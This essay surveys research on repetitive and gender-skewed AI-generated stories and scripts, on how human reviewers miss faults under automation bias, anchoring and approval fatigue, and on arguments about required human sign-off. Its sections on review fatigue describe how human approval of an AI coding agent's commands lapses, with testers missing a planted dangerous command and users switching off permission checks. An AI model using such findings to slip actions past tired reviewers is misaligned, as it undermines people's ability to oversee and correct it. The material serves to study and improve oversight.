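In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up!*, a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story without its ending and had it write 100 new ones. (They are not the team that built FilmAgent.) None resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 he said the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery. Read alone, any of these endings would seem like a reasonable choice by a writer who prefers a helpful policeman.

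Xu and colleagues turned this observation into a score. They cut a story into short segments and had a model write 20 alternative continuations at each cut. GPT-4 checked whether each continuation contained an event like the one in a given segment of the original. If a share p of the continuations contained it, the segment scored −log p. An event that appears in ten of the 20 scores 0.7, and one that appears once scores 3.0, so a higher score means a less predictable event. The segment's final score is a weighted average over all the earlier cuts. Cuts near the start of the story count for more, because repetition is more serious when a model reaches the same event from only a few sentences.

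The researchers tested 100 story premises, half of them from Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. The human-written versions scored significantly higher than those by GPT-4 and Llama 3. The researchers also scored some of Llama 3's stories against continuations written by GPT-4, which should have raised the scores sharply if the two models had different habits. The scores rose by 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the others, while the gap between Llama 3 and human writers was more than 6 points. A company would therefore gain little variety by switching between these two models.

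The score compares a human-written story with what a model would have written from the same opening, not with what other people would have written, so it can't show whether human writers repeat each other too. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) addressed this in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* by comparing stories from ten models with human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum. Human judges and three automatic methods consistently found the generated stories more alike than the human ones. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic story. That story was close to individual human stories, so a single generated story could look normal, but the generated stories as a group lacked the variety of the human ones.

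A better-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), covers many kinds of writing. It tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. It measured how similar the answers were in meaning by using software to convert them into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. For 79% of the sets of answers, the average similarity was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

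Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief express different ideas, but both are short sentences about time. When they paired answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study by Jiang and colleagues did so two to three times as often, so the shared request did not explain all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with answers to unrelated requests, but their current text describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

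Neither team had human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that most of the people they recruited online had used a language model. The evidence of repetition is therefore stronger for stories, where Thennal D K and Hatzel had a human comparison, than for open-ended answers in general.

Researchers disagree about whether better prompts help. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by rewording the request, such as by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. With the best wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. For stories, Thennal D K and Hatzel found that neither telling the model what to avoid nor raising the temperature made a meaningful difference. A company that rewrites its prompts would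 have to count again to see whether the change worked.

### Film and television scripts

Few researchers have audited generated screenplays for bias. *CML-Bench* (2025), a test built on excerpts from 100 classic film scripts, scores generated scripts for coherent dialogue, consistent characters and a reasonable plot, so a script in which every doctor is a man could get full marks.

The closest recent audit is *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, by Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026). They first asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). They then asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same question. They also had each model write material for films, videos, podcasts and images about a person doing these jobs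 and tasks, using prompts that didn't mention gender.

The models' direct answers were close to the survey, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. But when the same models generated material, the main characters shifted towards men by an average of 0.72 points on the scale, a statistically significant shift in six of the eight models. So a company can't check a tool for bias by asking it who works as a doctor, because the answer may not match the material it generates.

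The shift was significant when the prompts were in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant when the researchers asked in English for Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian characters. A streaming company that tests its tool in English and then uses it to write Hindi dramas could miss the problem. Instructions to avoid bias generally reduced the shift, but some produced too many women and moved the results further from the survey.

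Kazemi and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.3. As the calculation above shows, a low temperature strengthens any existing leaning, so a writer who uses a higher setting might see a smaller shift. Their headline figure combines film scripts with podcasts and image descriptions and covers only the main character.

Human-written films and series have a similar imbalance. Kazemi and colleagues cite research that found about three male characters for every female one. In a 2024 study of feature films from several countries, women made up 15.7% of doctors, 9.5% of political officials and 5.9% of professors, but 77.8% of nurses. In a 2016 study of American prime-time television and family films, 80.5% of the characters with jobs were male. These figures are from earlier years, and current productions may differ.

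By that standard, a model that made 35% of its doctors women would do better than the films in the 2024 study. But a human writer who always makes the surgeon a man affects only her own scripts, while a popular model that does the same affects scripts at every company that uses it. Human writers clearly do better on plots, at least in the studies of short stories and episode summaries.

### How many scripts an audit needs

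Suppose a production wants 50% of its doctors to be women, but the model makes only 35% of them women. If each script has two doctors, both are men in 42% of scripts (0.65 × 0.65), compared with 25% if the model met the target. A producer who reads one script with two male doctors therefore learns very little about whether the model is biased. If she initially thought the model was equally likely to have this bias or none, she should now put the chance of bias at 63%.

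Ten scripts would not be enough to establish bias either. They would contain 20 doctors, seven of them women on average, but an unbiased model would also produce seven or fewer women in about 13% of batches this size.

The standard formula for the number of characters needed is:

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the target, 0.50, and p₁ is the model's actual rate, 0.35. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. At 1.96, an audit of a model that meets the target will wrongly report a gap, in either direction, 5% of the time. The value of z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real gap. At 0.84, the audit will detect a gap of this size 80% of the time. With these numbers, the top of the formula is (0.98 + 0.40)², or about 1.91, and the bottom is 0.0225. The result is 85 doctors, or 43 scripts with two doctors each. The audit would report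 a shortage of women if 33 or fewer of the 85 were women.

The formula assumes that each doctor's sex is independent of the others'. That would be false if the 43 scripts were episodes of one series, because the same two doctors would appear in all of them and the audit would have a sample of two. Even in separate stories, a model that makes the first doctor a man may be more likely to make the second one a man. With two doctors per script, the company can correct for this by multiplying n by 1 + r, where r is the correlation between the sexes of the two doctors in a script. If r is 0.3, the audit needs about 111 doctors, or 56 scripts.

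The scripts must also come from the same model, with the same settings and similar prompts. The company must choose its target before counting the characters, and someone must record each character's sex correctly.

Smaller gaps take far more scripts to detect. If the model made 45% of its doctors women, the audit would need about 780 doctors, or 390 scripts. A small company will never commission that many, but it can cheaply generate test scripts with the prompts its writers use. Shieh and colleagues generated 1,000 stories for each prompt from each model.

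Checking many features at once also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a company checks an unbiased model on 20 unrelated features, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one. The simplest solution is to decide in advance which few features matter and to check any surprising result on a new batch of scripts.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes how to set up such an audit for sitcoms. The auditor generates many answers to an open prompt, such as a request for a synopsis about a young professional in New York. People or a language model then record whether each main character is a man or a woman, and the auditor compares the shares with a target. The paper notes that a language model used for this also needs checking. Kazemi and colleagues checked theirs against two human annotators. When the annotators agreed on a character's gender, the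 model gave the same answer 97% of the time.

Someone has to choose the target, because no formula can determine it. A production might aim for equal numbers of female and male doctors, or for the actual share of women among doctors in the country where the story is set. A model could meet one of these targets and miss the other.

Plots are more expensive to audit than characters. Xu and colleagues estimated that scoring a 500-word story takes 910 requests to a language model and costs about $7. The number of requests grows roughly with the square of the length, and by the same formula a full television script of about 11,700 words would take around 550,000. A company would do better to score one-page outlines.

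### What counting misses

The best-known count in film is the Bechdel test, which comes from a 1985 comic strip by the cartoonist Alison Bechdel. A film passes if it has at least two women who talk to each other about something other than a man. A hospital drama can pass because two nurses discuss a parking space for ten seconds. A film whose only characters are a woman surgeon and her male patient fails, even if she makes every important decision. The test also ignores race, class and occupation. It is more useful for comparing large groups of films than for judging one script. A low pass rate across a large group suggests that women rarely have scenes of their own.

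More detailed measures, such as screen time and the language of the dialogue, still leave out what the characters believe. *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (2026) tries to measure this in existing films by having a language model imitate each character, based on their dialogue and scenes, and answer survey questions about attitudes. The answers differed by gender in ways that fit how films portray men and women. But the model may have added its own stereotypes, which would make the method risky for auditing scripts that a similar model wrote.

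Counting nationalities would not have revealed the problem with the Ghanaian festival story either, since its characters were Ghanaian. In *Who Holds the Camera?*, Khattak, Cohen and Taylor call for "cultural authenticity audits" in filmmaking. For the festival story, that would probably mean finding a reader who knows Ghana well enough to notice what is missing.

A biased character or an unbalanced cast can also be deliberate. A drama set in a 1950s hospital may need a room full of male surgeons to show what its heroine is up against, and a story about racism usually needs racist characters. Correcting these scripts to match a target would ruin them. An audit can allow for this by counting only the characters whose sex or race the writer left unspecified. The company has to keep the prompts to do this, because the finished script does not show whether the writer asked for a male surgeon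 or the model supplied one.

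## How well human reviewers catch mistakes and bias

Portfolio audits find patterns across many scripts, but most approvals concern a single script, scene or shot. The reviewer has to notice a fault before she can reject the work. Whether she notices it depends on her skill, how rare faults are, what the software showed her first and how much else she has to approve that day.

### Review as detection

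Two rates describe how well a reviewer detects faults. The hit rate is the share of faulty items she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of faultless items she flags. She needs to do well on both, since flagging everything would give her a hit rate of 100%.

Suppose a company generates 1,000 scenes and 20 of them contain a fault, such as a nurse greeting a patient by name when the two have never met. A reviewer who catches 60% of faulty scenes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would catch 12 of the faulty scenes and miss eight. She would also flag 49 of the 980 sound scenes, so only 12 of her 61 flags, about one in five, would be correct.

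The reviewer still reduces the share of faulty scenes from 2% to 0.9%, since only eight of the 939 scenes she passes are faulty. But by a simple count of correct decisions, she does worse than someone who approves all 1,000 scenes without reading them. She is right about 943 scenes, and that person would be right about 980.

The share of her flags that are right is:

hp ÷ (hp + f(1 − p))

Here h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of scenes that are faulty. The table shows how the same reviewer's results change as faults become rarer.

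| Faulty scenes in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Sound scenes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 75% |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 50 | 6% |

When only five scenes are faulty, the reviewer is as skilled as before, but nearly all the scenes she flags are fine. Writers whose good scenes she keeps sending back may stop taking her seriously, and she may start to flag fewer scenes.

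Reviewers who flag fewer scenes also miss more faulty ones. In the standard model of detection, a reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each scene seems and flags the scene if that impression passes a threshold. Faulty scenes seem worse on average, but some sound scenes seem worse than some faulty ones. Suppose the impressions of each group follow bell curves of equal width, and a reviewer catches 60% of faulty scenes while wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones. If she raises her threshold until she flags only 1% of sound scenes, she will catch about 33% of faulty ones. Among 1,000 scenes, 20 of them faulty, she would then flag only ten sound scenes but miss 13 faulty ones instead of eight.

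People seem to adjust to how often problems occur without deciding to. In experiments where people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, they miss a larger share of the weapons when weapons are rare. Similarly, if software makes fewer mistakes, a script reviewer may catch a smaller share of them.

The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees which scenes are faulty. That is reasonable for a continuity error, but less so for flat dialogue. Bias may appear only as a pattern across many scripts, with no single faulty scene.

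### Following the software's recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a fault because the software gave no warning. For example, an executive might reject a good script after seeing a low score, or skim the third act because the automated coverage listed no problems there.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people respond to biased recommendations in hiring. They had 528 people screen applicants for 16 high- and low-status occupations. In each task, participants saw a job description and the names and résumés of five candidates. Two were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. A simulated AI recommended candidates, and the researchers controlled how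 strongly it favoured one race.

Participants with no AI, or with a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. When the AI was moderately biased towards either group, participants favoured that group too. When the bias was severe, they chose the candidates the AI favoured about 90% of the time. The equal rates without AI suggest that participants picked up the bias from the software, and their review removed very little of it.

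Wilson and colleagues also found that, in some circumstances, AI recommendations swayed even people who considered them poor or unimportant. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said people were willing to accept the AI's bias unless it was obvious. She also cited a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. A production company could promise the same for scripts, but the review would offer little protection if the readers usually agreed with the AI's score.

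One precaution is to have reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* includes an experiment that used this order with a much simpler task. Participants looked at 12 faces and judged whether the group was more happy or more sad. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. Even though they had already answered, participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Some of those changes may have been corrections, since a biased AI can still be right.

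### Anchoring on a first draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or version one sees. If an AI draft has a nurse resign by letter, the reviewer's notes will probably be about the letter. Asking whether she should resign at all takes more effort. Writers who work with an AI tool also see its suggestions before their own ideas are complete, and several experiments have measured how much this affects them.

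For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers didn't tell them that the suggestions were set to favor one side. Some participants got suggestions that social media is good for society, and others got suggestions that it is bad. A separate group of 500 people then judged which side each sentence took.

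People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. An assistant that opposed social media had about the same effect in the other direction. Yet participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and only 11.5% were written entirely by the model. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

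Haste explains part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistants moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38 points, and the posts of those who took four to six minutes by 0.20. The researchers did not assign these times, so the slower writers may have differed in other ways, such as having firmer opinions. But the effect was still clear among the slower writers, who had plenty of time to write five sentences.

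Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who wrote with an assistant that favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant, and their opinions shifted less, so new information cannot be the whole explanation.

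The second experiment tested whether warnings help. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the task and told others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions. This counts against relying on a label such as "this draft may contain bias". Williams-Ceci suggested that a warning might work only if it appeared alongside each biased suggestion, but the experiment did not test that.

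Most participants in a study of AI auto-complete did not notice the bias in its suggestions. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says he now writes down his own thoughts before using AI.

These experiments measured opinions on public questions soon after a short task, with assistants that the researchers had deliberately made one-sided. Commercial writing tools are unlikely to push a single view so consistently, and nobody knows how long the shift in opinion lasts. Still, the experiments raise a problem for sign-off, because a writer who develops a scene with a model and then approves it may be judging it by a standard that the model has changed. If the model's drafts keep ending in reconciliation, she may come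 to see that as the natural ending.

### Reviewers who share the model's assumptions

A reviewer who expects surgeons to be men will not question a script in which they are. Jakesch and colleagues found something similar when they asked participants whether an AI writing assistant's suggestions were balanced. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. The researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only after the task, so they may have put some participants in the wrong group.

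Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar found a similar difference between groups of reviewers. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes their three experiments with 769 people. Participants saw examples of the photographs used to train a system that recognises emotions. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In another, every face was white. The researchers then asked them whether the system treated all racial groups equally.

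In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), most participants noticed no bias. Black participants noticed it more often than white participants, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People became more suspicious when they saw the system make mistakes, such as misreading Black people's emotions while reading white people's correctly. The paper concludes that users judge whether a system is biased by its performance and largely overlook the data behind it.

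A biased script tool may make no visible mistake of this kind to raise a reviewer's suspicion. The study also suggests that who does the reviewing matters, but a diverse team would only partly solve the problem, since many Black participants missed the pattern too.

Shared assumptions also make a second reviewer less useful than she appears. In the example of the 20 faulty scenes, ten of the faults might be obvious, while the other ten fit what most people expect. If the first reviewer catches nine of the obvious faults and three of the others, the hit rate is still 60%, but seven of the eight remaining faults are the kind that people tend to overlook. A second reviewer with the same habits would catch about three of the eight, compared with about five if all the faults had been equally hard to spot. Almost every fault left after both reviews would fit common assumptions.

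### Deciding and creating

The experiments so far show people at their worst, partly because the researchers built the software to mislead them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results from different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

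People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The loss came from tasks in which participants chose between set options (g = −0.27). When participants created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

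The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found concern approving a scene more than writing one with AI, because approval is a decision and writing is a creative task. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly how sign-off works.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team tested both situations with the same study design. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good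 at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

A reviewer on a production may therefore help with one kind of fault and do harm with another. A producer who knows her series is probably better than the software at judging whether the nurse's farewell matters. The software may be better at checking that the nurse's age stays the same across 40 episodes. If the producer can overrule it on such details from memory, she could introduce errors.

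The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, such as software that classifies images. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, which combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the 2024 analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. The update also found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

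For the update, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step, so the exact figures are less certain than those from 2024. Both analyses also average over very different tasks, and neither can predict how well a particular reviewer will do with a particular tool.

### When there is too much to review

In most of these experiments, participants had one short task, but in a working production, software can generate scenes faster than anyone can read them. Software companies faced this problem earlier, and they keep detailed records of who reviewed what.

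Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague can read, comment on and approve before the change takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal ten months later.

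By then, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

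The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a nearly fixed amount of close attention to give and handled the extra work with quick approvals. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 61 had no human comment. By the end, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 245 of those 310 had no human comment.

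He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. For example, developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. But these measures miss many defects, and the study did not test how many faults the reviewers caught. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The company encouraged AI use and did not limit developers' spending on it, so the change may have been larger there than elsewhere.

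Findings from publicly available software are more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the completed pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, perhaps because many were for easy tasks. In AI research software, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very active contributors may account for it. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. People therefore sometimes put more effort into reviewing AI output, which makes a shortage of reviewers worse.

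Handing part of the review to AI may not solve the problem of keeping up with the work. Many developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said they needed AI to handle the volume of code reviews, but the results do not show that using it removes the difficulty.

The most direct evidence on approval fatigue comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these requests. The company published the figure to support replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

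An approval rate of 97% does not prove that a reviewer was careless. If 3% of the commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. The reviewer in the example above read every scene and passed 94% of them. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, somebody has to plant a fault and see who notices.

In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request partway through each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may also have been less careful to begin with.

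If the script reviewer caught faults at the testers' average rate, she would find about three of the 20 faulty scenes. At their rate after 50 requests, she would find one.

Users were far more critical when Claude Code showed them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of the plans. People may disagree with plans more often because plans involve more choices, so the two rates don't measure attention alone. But a plan also gives the user something worth reading, while a request to run one command interrupts her for a decision that is nearly always yes. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the software to stop asking about a type of command.

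### From hiring and coding to scripts

None of these studies tested professional script readers, producers or film editors, so they don't provide a hit rate for script review. The 60% in the example is an assumption. How relevant the studies' findings are to film and television depends on which decision the reviewer is making.

The hiring experiment is most relevant to ranking submissions. In both cases, a person chooses from a pile with a machine's recommendation in view, and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. The script reader's task is harder in one respect, because a reader with one script has nothing to compare it with, while Wilson's participants saw candidates of different races side by side and still followed the biased recommendations. But a reader who spends two hours on a script has much more to go on than someone with five résumés, and can form a view that outweighs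 the score. An executive who sees only the score and a summary is closer to the people in the experiment.

The results from coding apply best to long runs of small approvals, such as 300 proposed trims to an episode, where an editor clicking through them does much the same job as the testers at Anthropic. Approving a whole draft is more like reviewing a plan, and it would be wrong to expect a producer to miss 86% of the serious problems in a script she has read properly. Programmers can also run automatic tests that catch some of what a reviewer missed, but no such test can detect that the nurse's farewell has lost its point.

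The writing experiments come closest to a screenwriter's work, since participants wrote while a model suggested how the text should continue. But they wrote only a few sentences, for a small payment. A professional who knows her characters may resist suggestions more, or may accept them more readily when she is tired and close to a deadline.

Researchers could test reviewers directly by placing known faults in a set of scripts, about as rarely as they occur in practice, and giving the scripts to professional readers with and without automated coverage. The set would also need plenty of sound scripts to measure false alarms. This would be fairly simple for continuity errors, but for weak scenes, the researchers would first need several experienced readers to agree on which scenes were weak.

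## Arguments for and against required sign-off

The evidence on reviewers concerns how many faults sign-off would catch, but some arguments for and against sign-off don't depend on that. For example, an actor may want a say over a copy of her face even if the scene is flawless.

### Answering for the work

Christopher Nolan, the director of *Oppenheimer* and president of the DGA, has complained for years that companies use technology to avoid responsibility. In a podcast interview, he said the term "AI" is too broad and is "being used by companies to absolve themselves of responsibility", according to Film News' *Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations*. He was talking about AI companies that train on copyrighted films, and he wanted studios to defend their copyrights. He did not call for approval gates, and he praised the protections the DGA had already negotiated,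 Lindsay (2026) reported that November in *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections*.

Christopher Nolan said at a 2023 screening of *Oppenheimer* that people in the film business who talk about algorithms "just don't want to take responsibility for whatever that algorithm does", according to /Film's *Christopher Nolan Says Oppenheimer Is A 'Cautionary Tale' For AI Researchers*.

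A supporter of sign-off could turn this complaint into an argument with three premises. When a scene harms somebody, a person should have to answer for it. Software cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish software or make it pay damages. If the company names nobody in advance, the editor can blame the tool, the tool's developer can blame the editor's prompt, and the producer can say she never saw the scene. The company should therefore name a person who must approve the scene before using it.

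These premises do not quite lead to that conclusion. A company could name the person who answers for an episode without asking her to approve each change in it, and final cut already works roughly like this. To justify sign-off, the argument needs a fourth premise, that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a choice only if she had a chance to refuse it. That is plausible, but it means sign-off must give her a real chance to refuse.

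*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the system and the people who built it. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the design of the control room had helped cause it.

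Another of Elish's examples uses the phrase "sign off," as film contracts do. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its cars could change lanes by themselves if the driver would "sign off" on each change by clicking the turn signal. The human would keep all the responsibility even though the car did the driving. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies her idea to current AI. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that is dangerous for a patient, the blame falls on the nurse who was supposed to check its advice.

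Applied to film, the objection is that sign-off puts the blame on whoever approves a change, and that companies will give this job to somebody junior, which would protect the people who chose the tool and set the schedule. Suppose a post-production coordinator on the hospital drama has one afternoon to approve 300 trims, and one of them removes the line in which a patient agrees to an operation. Viewers complain that the series treats an assault as routine care. The log shows that the coordinator approved the trim, but it doesn't show which executive set the deadline.

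Elish does not claim that blame is always misplaced. She expects this mainly in the days after a well-publicised accident, when nobody knows the cause yet. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and headlines blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Misplaced blame isn't inevitable in film either, since Rai blamed Eros for the new ending of *Raanjhanaa* rather than whoever operated the software.

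The best reply to Elish is that the coordinator never gave sign-off, because she had no authority to refuse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions a person must meet to oversee software effectively. The first is causal power, which here means the ability to stop the cut. The second is epistemic access, which means being able to see what the software removed and understand why it matters. The other two are self-control and fitting intentions, which mean being in a state to act deliberately and being willing to make the effort. The coordinator may have met the last two, but she could not have had epistemic access with 300 trims in an afternoon, and nobody had given her the power to stop the cut.

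*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people notice when a choice isn't real. In the experiment, 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six options available to some people and greyed out the unsafe ones for others, leaving four, two or one to choose from. On the last flight, every action led to a crash so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

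Faas and colleagues found that participants with a single option felt less responsible than those with more. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one option did not hold the AI's developer more responsible to compensate, so a sign-off step with only an "approve" button could reduce the overall sense of responsibility in a company. The participants were amateurs in a simulation, and the study measured only how responsible they felt.

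All participants in the experiment could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them would not have saved the drone. An editor may be in the same position. If an episode is four minutes too long an hour before delivery, it will still be too long if she rejects the agent's cut. To reject it in practice, she would need time to make another cut, or a second version to choose from.

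### Approving a bad system

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects to required review on different grounds. He examined 41 policies on software used by courts, police forces, welfare agencies and other public bodies. He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring review still makes officials and the public feel that a faulty tool is safe. He concludes that such requirements reduce scrutiny of the tools without reliably reducing the harm they do.

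Green's main example is a 2016 decision in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk, as long as they kept their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that cannot change a sentence is useless, but if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy remain.

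Companies can also use human review to promote their software as accurate while playing down its influence on decisions. Austria's public employment service praised its software as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people worried about its limits. A studio could similarly tell investors that its script-scoring software finds hits, and tell writers that the score doesn't determine the outcome because an executive signs off on every rejection.

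Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not solve the problem if the company should not be using the tool at all. Every scene with a synthetic performer could be good and have a careful producer's approval, even if no one at the company had decided whether to replace actors.

Green wants agencies to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it, show evidence that people can oversee it, and submit the justification and evidence for public approval. He is not arguing for software that runs without people. A studio has no voters to consult, but before buying a tool it could still test whether its reviewers find faults.

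He also wants the role of software to depend on how much discretion a decision requires and how reliable the tool is. Only people should make a decision that needs a lot of discretion if the tool is unreliable, but software can do most or all of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the tool is reliable. Removing hiss from a recording needs little discretion, while deciding whether the nurse leaves the series needs a lot, so by his criteria a person should make that decision. His objection is strongest against a company that relies on sign-off instead of testing its tools.

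His evidence also comes mostly from prediction tasks, such as predicting which defendants will commit another crime. Software often does better than people at these tasks, but nobody has shown that it is better than an experienced writer at judging an ending.

### Biased reviewers

Green also found evidence that human reviewers add their own bias. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

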